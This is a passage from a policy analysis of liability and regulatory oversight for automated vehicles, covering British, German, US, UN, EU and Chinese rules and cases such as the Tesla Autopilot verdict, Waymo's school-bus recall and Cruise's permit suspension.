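According to the official text, updated to 12 June 2026, most of the 2024 Act was not yet in force, including the authorisation scheme, the user's immunity and the offence of withholding safety information. Permits for automated passenger services had been available since 15 May, but a company that wants to run a taxi-like service also needs consent from the local taxi-licensing authority. The government said in 2025 that it expected to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, British drivers can't rely on the immunity, whatever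 a carmaker claims about its system.

### Germany and the vehicle's keeper

German law makes the keeper liable first. The keeper, usually the owner, is the person or company that has the use of the vehicle and pays its running costs. Since 1909 keepers have had to pay for injuries their vehicles cause on the road even if they did nothing wrong, with an exception for extraordinary outside events. Compulsory insurance covers this liability. Total compensation for deaths and injuries in one crash is normally limited to €5 million, or €10 million if the crash results from automated driving.

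A driver is also liable unless they can prove they were not at fault. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), Germany permits Level 3 driving if the driver uses the system as intended and can take back control at any time. A driver who was writing an email with the system on can therefore defend against a claim by showing that the system had issued no demand to take back control and that nothing was obviously wrong.

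In a Level 4 vehicle the keeper's liability stays the same, but nobody on board has a driver's duties. The keeper must maintain the vehicle, arrange for a technical supervisor, and insure the supervisor's liability too. Supervisors are liable for their own negligence if a victim proves it. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, show the authorities that its electronics are secure against attack, and provide training for those who operate it. The manufacturer pays for a crash if somebody proves the vehicle was defective.

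That proof may get easier under a new directive on product liability, which EU countries must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly covers software, and it lets a court presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.

German criminal law punishes only individuals, so prosecutors would have to find a particular engineer, manager or supervisor whose carelessness caused the harm. A company can receive a regulatory fine.

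### American lawsuits and California's notices

In the United States, compensation is mostly a matter of state law. A victim can sue a driver for negligence, or a manufacturer for a defective design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. The victim usually has to prove the case, often with paid experts and data that the manufacturer holds. States differ in how they divide damages when several parties are at fault.

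Some states have decided who answers for traffic violations. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for this purpose. California had left a gap that let driverless cars break traffic rules without a ticket, the Miami Herald reported when the state announced new rules in April 2026.

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a violation by an autonomous vehicle can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains the procedure in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer can leave the notice in the vehicle with its registration papers. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as a danger to others. A manufacturer that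 misses the deadline can lose its driverless permit.

The instructions list no fine for the violation itself. The DMV investigates each notice, decides what the company has to fix, and may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit if it can't, according to The Washington Times (2026). This makes more sense than a ticket for a company with thousands of identical vehicles, because a $200 fine would be trivial and an order to correct the software could stop the same violation across the fleet. But its effect depends on how often the DMV acts, since revoking a permit is so drastic that a company may not expect it.

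### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

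Tesla has said that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. McGee testified that he expected the car to brake if something was in front of it. He had settled with the plaintiffs separately, so Tesla was the only defendant at the 2025 trial in Miami. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective, in part because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla had not warned drivers properly.

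In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and put the total loss at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

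Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, complaining among other things that the jury had heard public claims about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

### The appeal

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the company was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash. The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence to find that safety claims about Autopilot had misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*,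 2026).

Business groups have supported Tesla. An association of manufacturers argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to a legal duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The objection has some merit, because a jury would be setting a design standard years after the car was built. But a company that sells unusual automation may need unusual safeguards, in which case industry practice is a poor guide.

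The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive award only if the court based it on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation. The award is 4.7 times that share but only about 1.6 times the whole $129 million loss. If the court used Tesla's share, the company would owe about $170 million in all.

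*Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), by the pro-business legal group WLF, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that punitive damages encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

### What the verdict establishes

The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when a driver has plainly ignored its instruction to pay attention. The jury blamed McGee for two-thirds of the loss but still found that Tesla had contributed.

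The verdict doesn't establish that Autopilot is defective in general, or that the maker of a supervised system counts as its driver. Another jury could decide differently on similar facts, and two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. The trial concerned a 2019 car, built years before the recall that strengthened Tesla's checks on drivers. A ruling on appeal would matter more for later cases, particularly if the judges decide whether a manufacturer has to design for foreseeable misuse.

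McGee could have prevented this crash just by leaving the phone on the floor, and Tesla could have prevented it by keeping Autopilot off that kind of road or monitoring its drivers more closely. Tesla's total bill is nearly twice the whole loss, which looks excessive for a single crash. It looks less excessive if most people hurt in similar crashes never sue, because Tesla would otherwise pay for only a small part of the total harm.

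### One crash in three legal systems

The roadworks example shows how much legal responsibility depends on who was driving. The car follows the old white lines through the cones and seriously injures a road worker. In one version, the car has a Level 2 system, and the woman is watching the road but expects the car to follow the yellow lines. In the other, she is writing an email while a Level 3 system drives, and the system issues no transition demand.

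| | She was supervising | The ADS was driving |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, with the 2024 Act in force | Her insurer pays if she was negligent; she may face prosecution | Her insurer pays without proof of fault; she is immune; the self-driving entity may face sanctions |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer pays without proof of fault; she may face prosecution | The keeper's insurer pays in the same way; she has a good defence if nothing obvious was wrong |
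| California | The worker must prove that she was negligent, that the car was defective, or both | The worker will usually have to prove that the car was defective |

In the supervised version, the British and German rules work well for compensating the worker but poorly for holding the manufacturer responsible. The manufacturer could have made the system recognise temporary lines or hand back control before the roadworks, but it pays nothing unless someone proves a defect. The woman may get a criminal record for a mistake that attentive drivers also made in Victor and colleagues' track test. If she had been looking at her phone, it would be fair to hold her to account, because she could easily have prevented the crash.

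In California, the worker can sue the manufacturer directly and may have little choice, because a driver there can legally carry as little as $30,000 of insurance for one person's injuries. But the Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and few injured people can wait that long or find lawyers willing to take such a case.

In Britain and Germany, an insurer pays first when the ADS was driving, though the insurer could not have prevented the crash either. This is still sensible if the insurer then recovers the money from the manufacturer. The insurer has experts and may have seen other crashes involving the same model, but proving a software defect could cost more than a modest claim is worth. If it decides not to try, it will raise its premiums, and car owners will pay for the manufacturer's mistake. British sanctions would partly address this problem because they require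 only a traffic infraction by the vehicle.

Liability is simpler for driverless taxis when one company builds the driving technology, owns the fleet and insures it, because the company that pays under all three systems is then also the one that could have prevented the harm.

### Whether protecting users makes them careless

A user who can't be convicted for her car's driving has less reason to look up when something seems wrong. Under the British Act, a user-in-charge who sees a worker in the car's path and does nothing commits no driving offence, unless a transition period has run out. German law, by contrast, requires the user to take over when it is obvious that the system can no longer cope.

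The German duty to respond to obvious hazards places little burden on the fallback user and might occasionally save a life. The risk is that courts will judge with hindsight, because a hazard that looks obvious in a courtroom may not have been obvious to someone reading an email. If courts applied the duty broadly, the fallback user would have to supervise the vehicle. Courts should treat a burst tyre as obvious, but not temporary yellow lines.

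Defenders of the British immunity can reply that the manufacturer controls the design. It decides where the system works, how early it issues a demand and how the car stops if nobody responds, and the user can't change any of this. The threat of a conviction also does little to prevent inattention. This reply is convincing for the driving itself, but not for things the user does control, such as staying sober and not setting off in a damaged car. The Act still holds her responsible for those.

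Manufacturers might respond to the immunity by making their systems issue demands at the slightest uncertainty. This could protect them because the user's duties return when the transition period ends. The Act limits this tactic by requiring the car to drive safely throughout the period and to handle a failure to respond. A regulator could check for it by counting how many demands each system issues per thousand miles and how many of them the road conditions justified.

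## How vehicle regulators judge oversight before and after approval

Courts deal with an automated vehicle after it has hurt someone, but vehicle regulators can step in earlier. In some countries they examine a new vehicle before it can be sold, and in others they wait until something has gone wrong.

### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, a manufacturer submits a design to a government authority, such as RDW in the Netherlands. The authority, or a testing firm it appoints, examines documents and sample vehicles. If the design passes, the manufacturer may sell vehicles built to it. The EU, Japan and South Korea use type approval. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they also recognise one another's approvals under UN regulations, so a manufacturer needs approval from only one authority and can choose which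 one.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can sell them without prior government approval. NHTSA tests some models, investigates problems and can order recalls. Sidley points out that federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective. A standard can therefore set a maximum stopping distance from 100 km/h, but it can't simply require "enough human oversight".

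Neither system is well placed to judge oversight. A type-approval authority has to decide before many ordinary people have used the vehicle, so it has little evidence of how they will behave. NHTSA can wait for that evidence, but the public bears the risk in the meantime.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to The Star's *UN adopts new driverless rules* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 sets nearly the same technical requirements for members of a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada, but it binds each member only once that member writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start the process of adopting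 the text and give written reasons if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it.

The United Nations opened an objection period for Regulation 185 on 30 July that runs until 30 January 2027, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Unless more than a fifth of the countries object, the regulation takes effect as soon as the period ends, except in countries that have objected or said they will not apply it yet. Before it takes effect, no authority can approve a vehicle under it. The countries seem unlikely to block it, because the EU, Japan and Britain all supported the text.

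A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the session report.

| Part of the rules | What the manufacturer must do | What an assessor can learn about oversight |
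|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety from design to retirement, with regular internal and external audits | Whether anyone checks how well operators and remote staff do their jobs |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk | Which risks the manufacturer expects a person to control |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulations are credible | How the ADS copes when nobody helps |
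| In-service reporting | Monitor vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them | Whether people do in practice what the safety case assumed |
| Data recording | Store safety-related data and make it available in a standard format | What the ADS was doing before a crash |

The audit covers the company as well as the vehicle, so it can reveal oversight failures that a track test of the car would not. For example, an auditor at Uber in early 2018 could have asked who was reviewing the recordings of its safety operators, and would have found that hardly anyone was.

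The driving requirements are short and general. For example, in the draft that Sidley describes, an ADS must not cause a collision by the way it drives, and it must try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid.

### Who decides whether the human role is adequate

Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer proposes what people will do, and the approval authority accepts or rejects the manufacturer's argument. A country that adopts the Global Technical Regulation can have another assessor make that decision.

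The authority has more requirements to apply to some human roles than to others. AUTOCRYPT explains that the rules separate features that need a fallback user from features that don't. Features that need one must meet specific requirements for checking that the user is ready. There are almost no requirements for remote assistants, on whom many driverless vehicles depend. GlobalAutoRegs records that in May 2026 the drafting group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions had not addressed.

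In October a British government paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, proposed sorting remote support into four categories: switching an ADS off, managing a fleet, assisting and driving. The group would first agree on definitions, without adding requirements. Later it might consider what an ADS must do when expected remote help doesn't come. That requirement seems more urgent than the definitions after the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan.

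Until the group acts, an authority has to judge remote staff under the general duty to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. A strict authority could use this duty to demand error rates for every type of question the assistants answer, while a more lenient one could accept a training manual. Another British paper from the same series found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them, and that some instructions match no requirement. Because of these mismatches, two authorities could accept very different evidence for the same claim.

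In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals. Under mutual recognition, a country may therefore have to rely on foreign experts' judgment of taxis that will drive on its own streets.

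GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date for the guidance meant to keep authorities consistent, a month or two after Regulation 185 could take effect. Officials from different countries have also begun meeting to compare how they apply the rules, and their mandate runs until November 2028.

### The EU's own rules

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and they describe human roles more precisely than the UN texts do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows an operator on board to switch the ADS on or off, request a stop, or confirm a manoeuvre the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator may also request a move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. A remote operator may do the same from outside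 the vehicle if it is safe, but neither operator may drive.

The manufacturer must tell the authority when the ADS will call on an operator, how the two will interact, and what will keep unauthorised people from intervening. This gives the authority an obvious opportunity to ask about ambiguous questions like the one in Austin, where a remote assistant's answer sent a taxi past a loading school bus.

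Even after a fully automated vehicle is approved, EU countries keep the right to regulate where it may drive and how safely local transport services operate it. A city or national transport authority may therefore be better placed than the authority that approves the vehicle to ask how many remote staff will be on duty.

The EU has also limited how many of these vehicles reach the road. Under a scheme for small production runs, companies can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. At that rate, registering a fleet the size of Waymo's in early 2026 would take two years if every vehicle were the same type. The cap is crude, but it limits the damage from any kind of approval mistake.

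In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* prepared for lifting the cap, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h. Their operating manual must list every role needed for safe operation and who is responsible for each. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. A similar list of roles would be useful for driverless taxis, whose safety depends on more people.

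### China's permits

China combines national approval of the vehicle with local permission to use it. Four ministries announced a pilot scheme in November 2023 under which a manufacturer and the company that will run the vehicles apply together for Level 3 or Level 4 models. The first two Level 3 permits, issued in December 2025, limited the cars to designated roads and fleet companies. The authorities can therefore assess the operator along with the car, and a fleet company can train its users and monitor how they respond to transition demands.

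China's transport ministry set a rule of one remote operator for every three driverless taxis in its guidelines of December 2023, though China has since loosened it. Within a designated area, the guidelines let a city government replace the person on board with remote staff. Inspectors can easily check a ratio, but it doesn't account for how often the vehicles need help.

China is also preparing a national regulation for automated driving systems. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the text built on the UN's draft Global Technical Regulation and added more detailed provisions.

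### American standards written for human drivers

Most American vehicle standards assume that a person is driving. For instance, they require a foot-operated brake and mirrors that show the driver the road behind. A car that keeps this equipment can comply even when nobody is in the driver's seat, so Waymo could remove the driver from ordinary cars without asking NHTSA.

Amazon's Zoox could not do this because its taxi has no steering wheel or pedals. Such a manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which federal law normally limits to 2,500 vehicles a year. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA cleared Zoox to charge for rides once it also has state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had supplied promises but no data to show its vehicles could operate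 safely on public roads.

In the United States, a company needs a federal review to remove a vehicle's pedals but not to remove its driver. NHTSA can also set conditions when it grants an exemption. When it exempted a small delivery vehicle made by Nuro in 2020, it required the company to report regularly on how the vehicle was operating. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals, and the proposal was still pending at the end of July. Updating old standards is reasonable, since a pedal that nobody can reach doesn't make anyone safer. But if vehicles without controls no longer need exemptions, NHTSA will lose one of its few chances to set conditions before they carry passengers.

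The UN forum amended about 90 older regulations so that they also work for vehicles without driver controls, and at the same meeting it adopted new rules for automated driving systems. The United States still had no federal safety rule for these systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech.

Congress could change this. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over these vehicles and aim to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA has also begun updating its guidance, which will remain voluntary for companies. In July it listed possible chapters, including ones on remote assistance and safety cases, and it is taking comments until July 2027.

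### Crash reports and state permits

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) and the more serious crashes involving Level 2 systems. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company must report a serious ADS crash within five days and can report minor ones monthly.

The order provided the data for the most useful independent study of Waymo's safety, but it has large gaps. According to ABC News, IIHS complains that most companies don't report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The order doesn't require a company to report that its taxi passed a loading school bus if the taxi hit no one, because no crash occurred. Companies also don't have to report how often a safety operator or a remote assistant prevented a crash.

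States decide whether a vehicle may run with nobody on board, and their rules differ a lot. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and public service. A company also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. Applicants for driverless testing have had to show that they have a data link to the vehicle, a training programme for remote operators and a plan for dealing with the police. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation for driverless vehicles. A company gets this authorisation largely by declaring that its vehicles meet the conditions, such as being able to obey traffic law and stop safely if the ADS fails.

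### One driverless taxi on two routes

Suppose a company wants to run 600 taxis without steering wheels or pedals in one city, with 15 remote assistants on duty at a time.

On the UN route, the company applies to an approval authority. The authority audits the company's safety management system, reads the safety case, runs its own tests and approves the design. The company then asks the national or city transport authority for permission to carry passengers.

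In the US, the company certifies that its taxi meets every federal standard it can and asks NHTSA for an exemption from the rest. In California, it then applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for its driverless permits and to the utilities commission for permission to charge fares.

| What needs judging | UN route | US route, in California |
|---|---|---|
| How well the ADS drives with nobody to correct it | Examined: audit, safety case and tests | No general federal check before launch; the state reviews the company's application |
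| The missing steering wheel and pedals | Examined under the amended UN regulations | Examined by NHTSA for the exemption |
| Whether 15 assistants are enough on a bad day | No specific requirement | Partly: state law requires enough staff to respond immediately |
| Whether the assistants answer correctly | No specific requirement | Not examined: the state asks about training, not results |
| What a taxi does when no help comes | Partly: it must be able to stop safely, but no requirement deals with missing remote help | Partly: it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition |
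| Wrong answers that cause no crash | Depends on what the authority counts as a reportable event | No routine report |

The UN route examines the driving much more thoroughly before launch than California's does. California's rules are stronger in one respect, because they require enough remote staff. Neither route requires anyone to check that the staff give correct answers.

A safe stop can also be harder to judge than the table suggests. If the ADS stops one of these taxis in a fast lane and a lorry hits it, the taxi had reached a stable, stopped state, but its position may still have caused the crash. In July 2026 the group drafting the UN guidance left such cases for its next phase of work.

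According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new working group planned its first meeting for 7 to 11 December 2026, with the first set of amendments due by January 2028 and the last by January 2029. Regulation 185 took about a year to get from the working party's approval to the end of the objection period. At that pace, a UN requirement for remote assistance would take effect in early 2030 if it came with the last amendments. It could take effect a year earlier if the group included it in the first set.

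### The school-bus recall

Regulators need to revisit their decisions because an approval can turn out to be wrong or become obsolete with a later software version. Such reviews make up most of NHTSA's work in the United States.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus that was letting children off. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and along its other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation 25 days later, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

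NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. Its file listed no incidents reported by Waymo, because nobody had crashed. But Waymo's vehicles were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged the likelihood of similar earlier incidents to be "high". Reuters reported that by late November the school district in Austin had counted 19 violations since August, five of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

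In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that didn't require a garage visit. Its taxis passed more school buses in Austin in January, and in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked.

A recall may not be enough in cases like the January incident with the remote assistant. A recall corrects a defect in a vehicle, but that mistake also involved a person's answer, and it is less clear how far NHTSA's power over defects covers work done in a control room.

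NHTSA could have tested the repair faster than it did. Austin's 19 violations over about 13 weeks average almost 1.5 a week, and at that rate the chance of seeing none in three school weeks would have been under 2%. Three weeks without a violation would have been good evidence of an improvement, provided the taxis met as many buses as before. Until then, Waymo could have kept its taxis off bus routes when children were boarding, as the school district had asked. Instead, one of the January violations happened just before 8 a.m. on a school day.

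The same reasoning partly supports Waymo's statement in November that it had received no citations since March. At the old rate, Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in 20 school weeks. But a violation doesn't always lead to a citation, so NHTSA should check the claim against footage from the buses. Austin could count violations only because its buses carry cameras, and almost no other traffic rule is monitored this way.

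### California's suspension of Cruise

California's regulators can act faster than NHTSA because they control permits. In August 2023 the utilities commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect but left in place its permit for testing with a safety operator. In effect, the DMV required more human oversight rather than banning the cars. Cruise resumed driving in Phoenix in 2024 with people at the wheel. NHTSA ordinarily has no power to require a safety operator. Its investigation led to a recall of 950 cars, in which Cruise changed how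 its software responded after a collision.

The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown DMV officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video in some meetings with regulators, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging themselves.

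Cruise also left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA, although the company's own recordings showed it. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for this, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. The UN requirement to store data that an authority can read for itself would help in such a case, as long as the authority collects the data and doesn't wait for the company to play the video.

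### Data that would justify more or less oversight

Regulators now mostly react to a shocking crash or a pattern in the news. To adjust oversight earlier, they would need to know how often the ADS makes dangerous mistakes and how many of those mistakes people catch.

| Measure | Reason to raise oversight | Reason to lower it | Do regulators have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles, for each software version | The rate rises after an update | The rate stays low with nobody helping | Crashes yes, miles mostly no |
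| Traffic violations and near misses | They continue after a repair | They become rare, including near children | A few, from police, cameras and the press |
| What would have happened without each intervention | People often prevent serious crashes | People prevent almost none | Not routinely; companies can simulate it |
| Dangerous mistakes that nobody corrected | Operators miss a growing share | The ADS makes very few, caught or not | No |
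| Wrong answers from remote assistants | Some of them send vehicles into danger | Vehicles reliably reject them | No |
| Late responses to transition demands | More users fail to respond in time | None: the car still needs a user | Cars can record them, but nobody publishes totals |

Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate remote assistance, though he accepts that remote help isn't inherently unsafe and may be a valuable backup. If the agency investigates, it should count remote assistants' wrong answers as well as the vehicles' requests for help. Counting only requests would encourage companies to build taxis that don't request help when they need it.

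Near misses are promising as evidence of safety because they are far more common than crashes. European Commission researchers tested simple measures of danger on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front did best, with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

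That is good enough to compare fleets but not to judge single events. Suppose one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, and a measure flags 70% of those stretches and 10% of the rest. Only about one flagged stretch in 1,400 would end in a crash. The drivers in the recordings were also human, and an ADS with faster reactions may safely follow at distances that would be dangerous for a person. Regulators would have to check the measures on automated vehicles before relying on them.

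### Safety cases and the maker's own evidence

The argument for judging vehicles by a safety case is that no fixed list of tests could cover all of them. A shuttle on a campus and a lorry on a motorway have different hazards, and a company can tune its software to pass a test it knows in advance. To make a safety case, the manufacturer must find the hazards of its own system and explain what it has done about each. An authority can then object to problems that no test covers, such as Cruise's programmed response to a side impact.

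Fixed tests can still work for a narrow task. The EU's rules for self-parking cars require tests with a small object in up to eight places, including just past the top of a ramp and around a bend. Car parks are fairly alike and their traffic is slow, so the list covers much of what matters. City streets are too varied for a fixed list to do the same, but an authority could add fixed tests for known dangers, such as a stopped school bus with other cars driving past it.

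The main criticism of safety cases is that the manufacturer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and knows the system far better than the authority. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years. A company with hundreds of millions of driverless miles could easily make the same mistake about a rare fault.

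New kinds of software may make safety cases harder to check. Japan has asked the UN group to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Investigators may be unable to explain why such a system made a mistake, or to reproduce the mistake. Its safety case would have to depend more on results and less on explanations of how the system works.

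These objections justify a stronger assessor, but not a return to fixed tests alone. The draft Global Technical Regulation lets authorities require demonstrations and further tests, so an authority could test the system in scenes the manufacturer hasn't seen. It could also take records directly from vehicles and pay engineers to look for flaws in the manufacturer's argument. RDW keeps its file on Tesla's system confidential because it contains commercial information. But an authority could withhold the software and sensor designs and still publish the manufacturer's claims about its users or remote staff, with the results that support each one.
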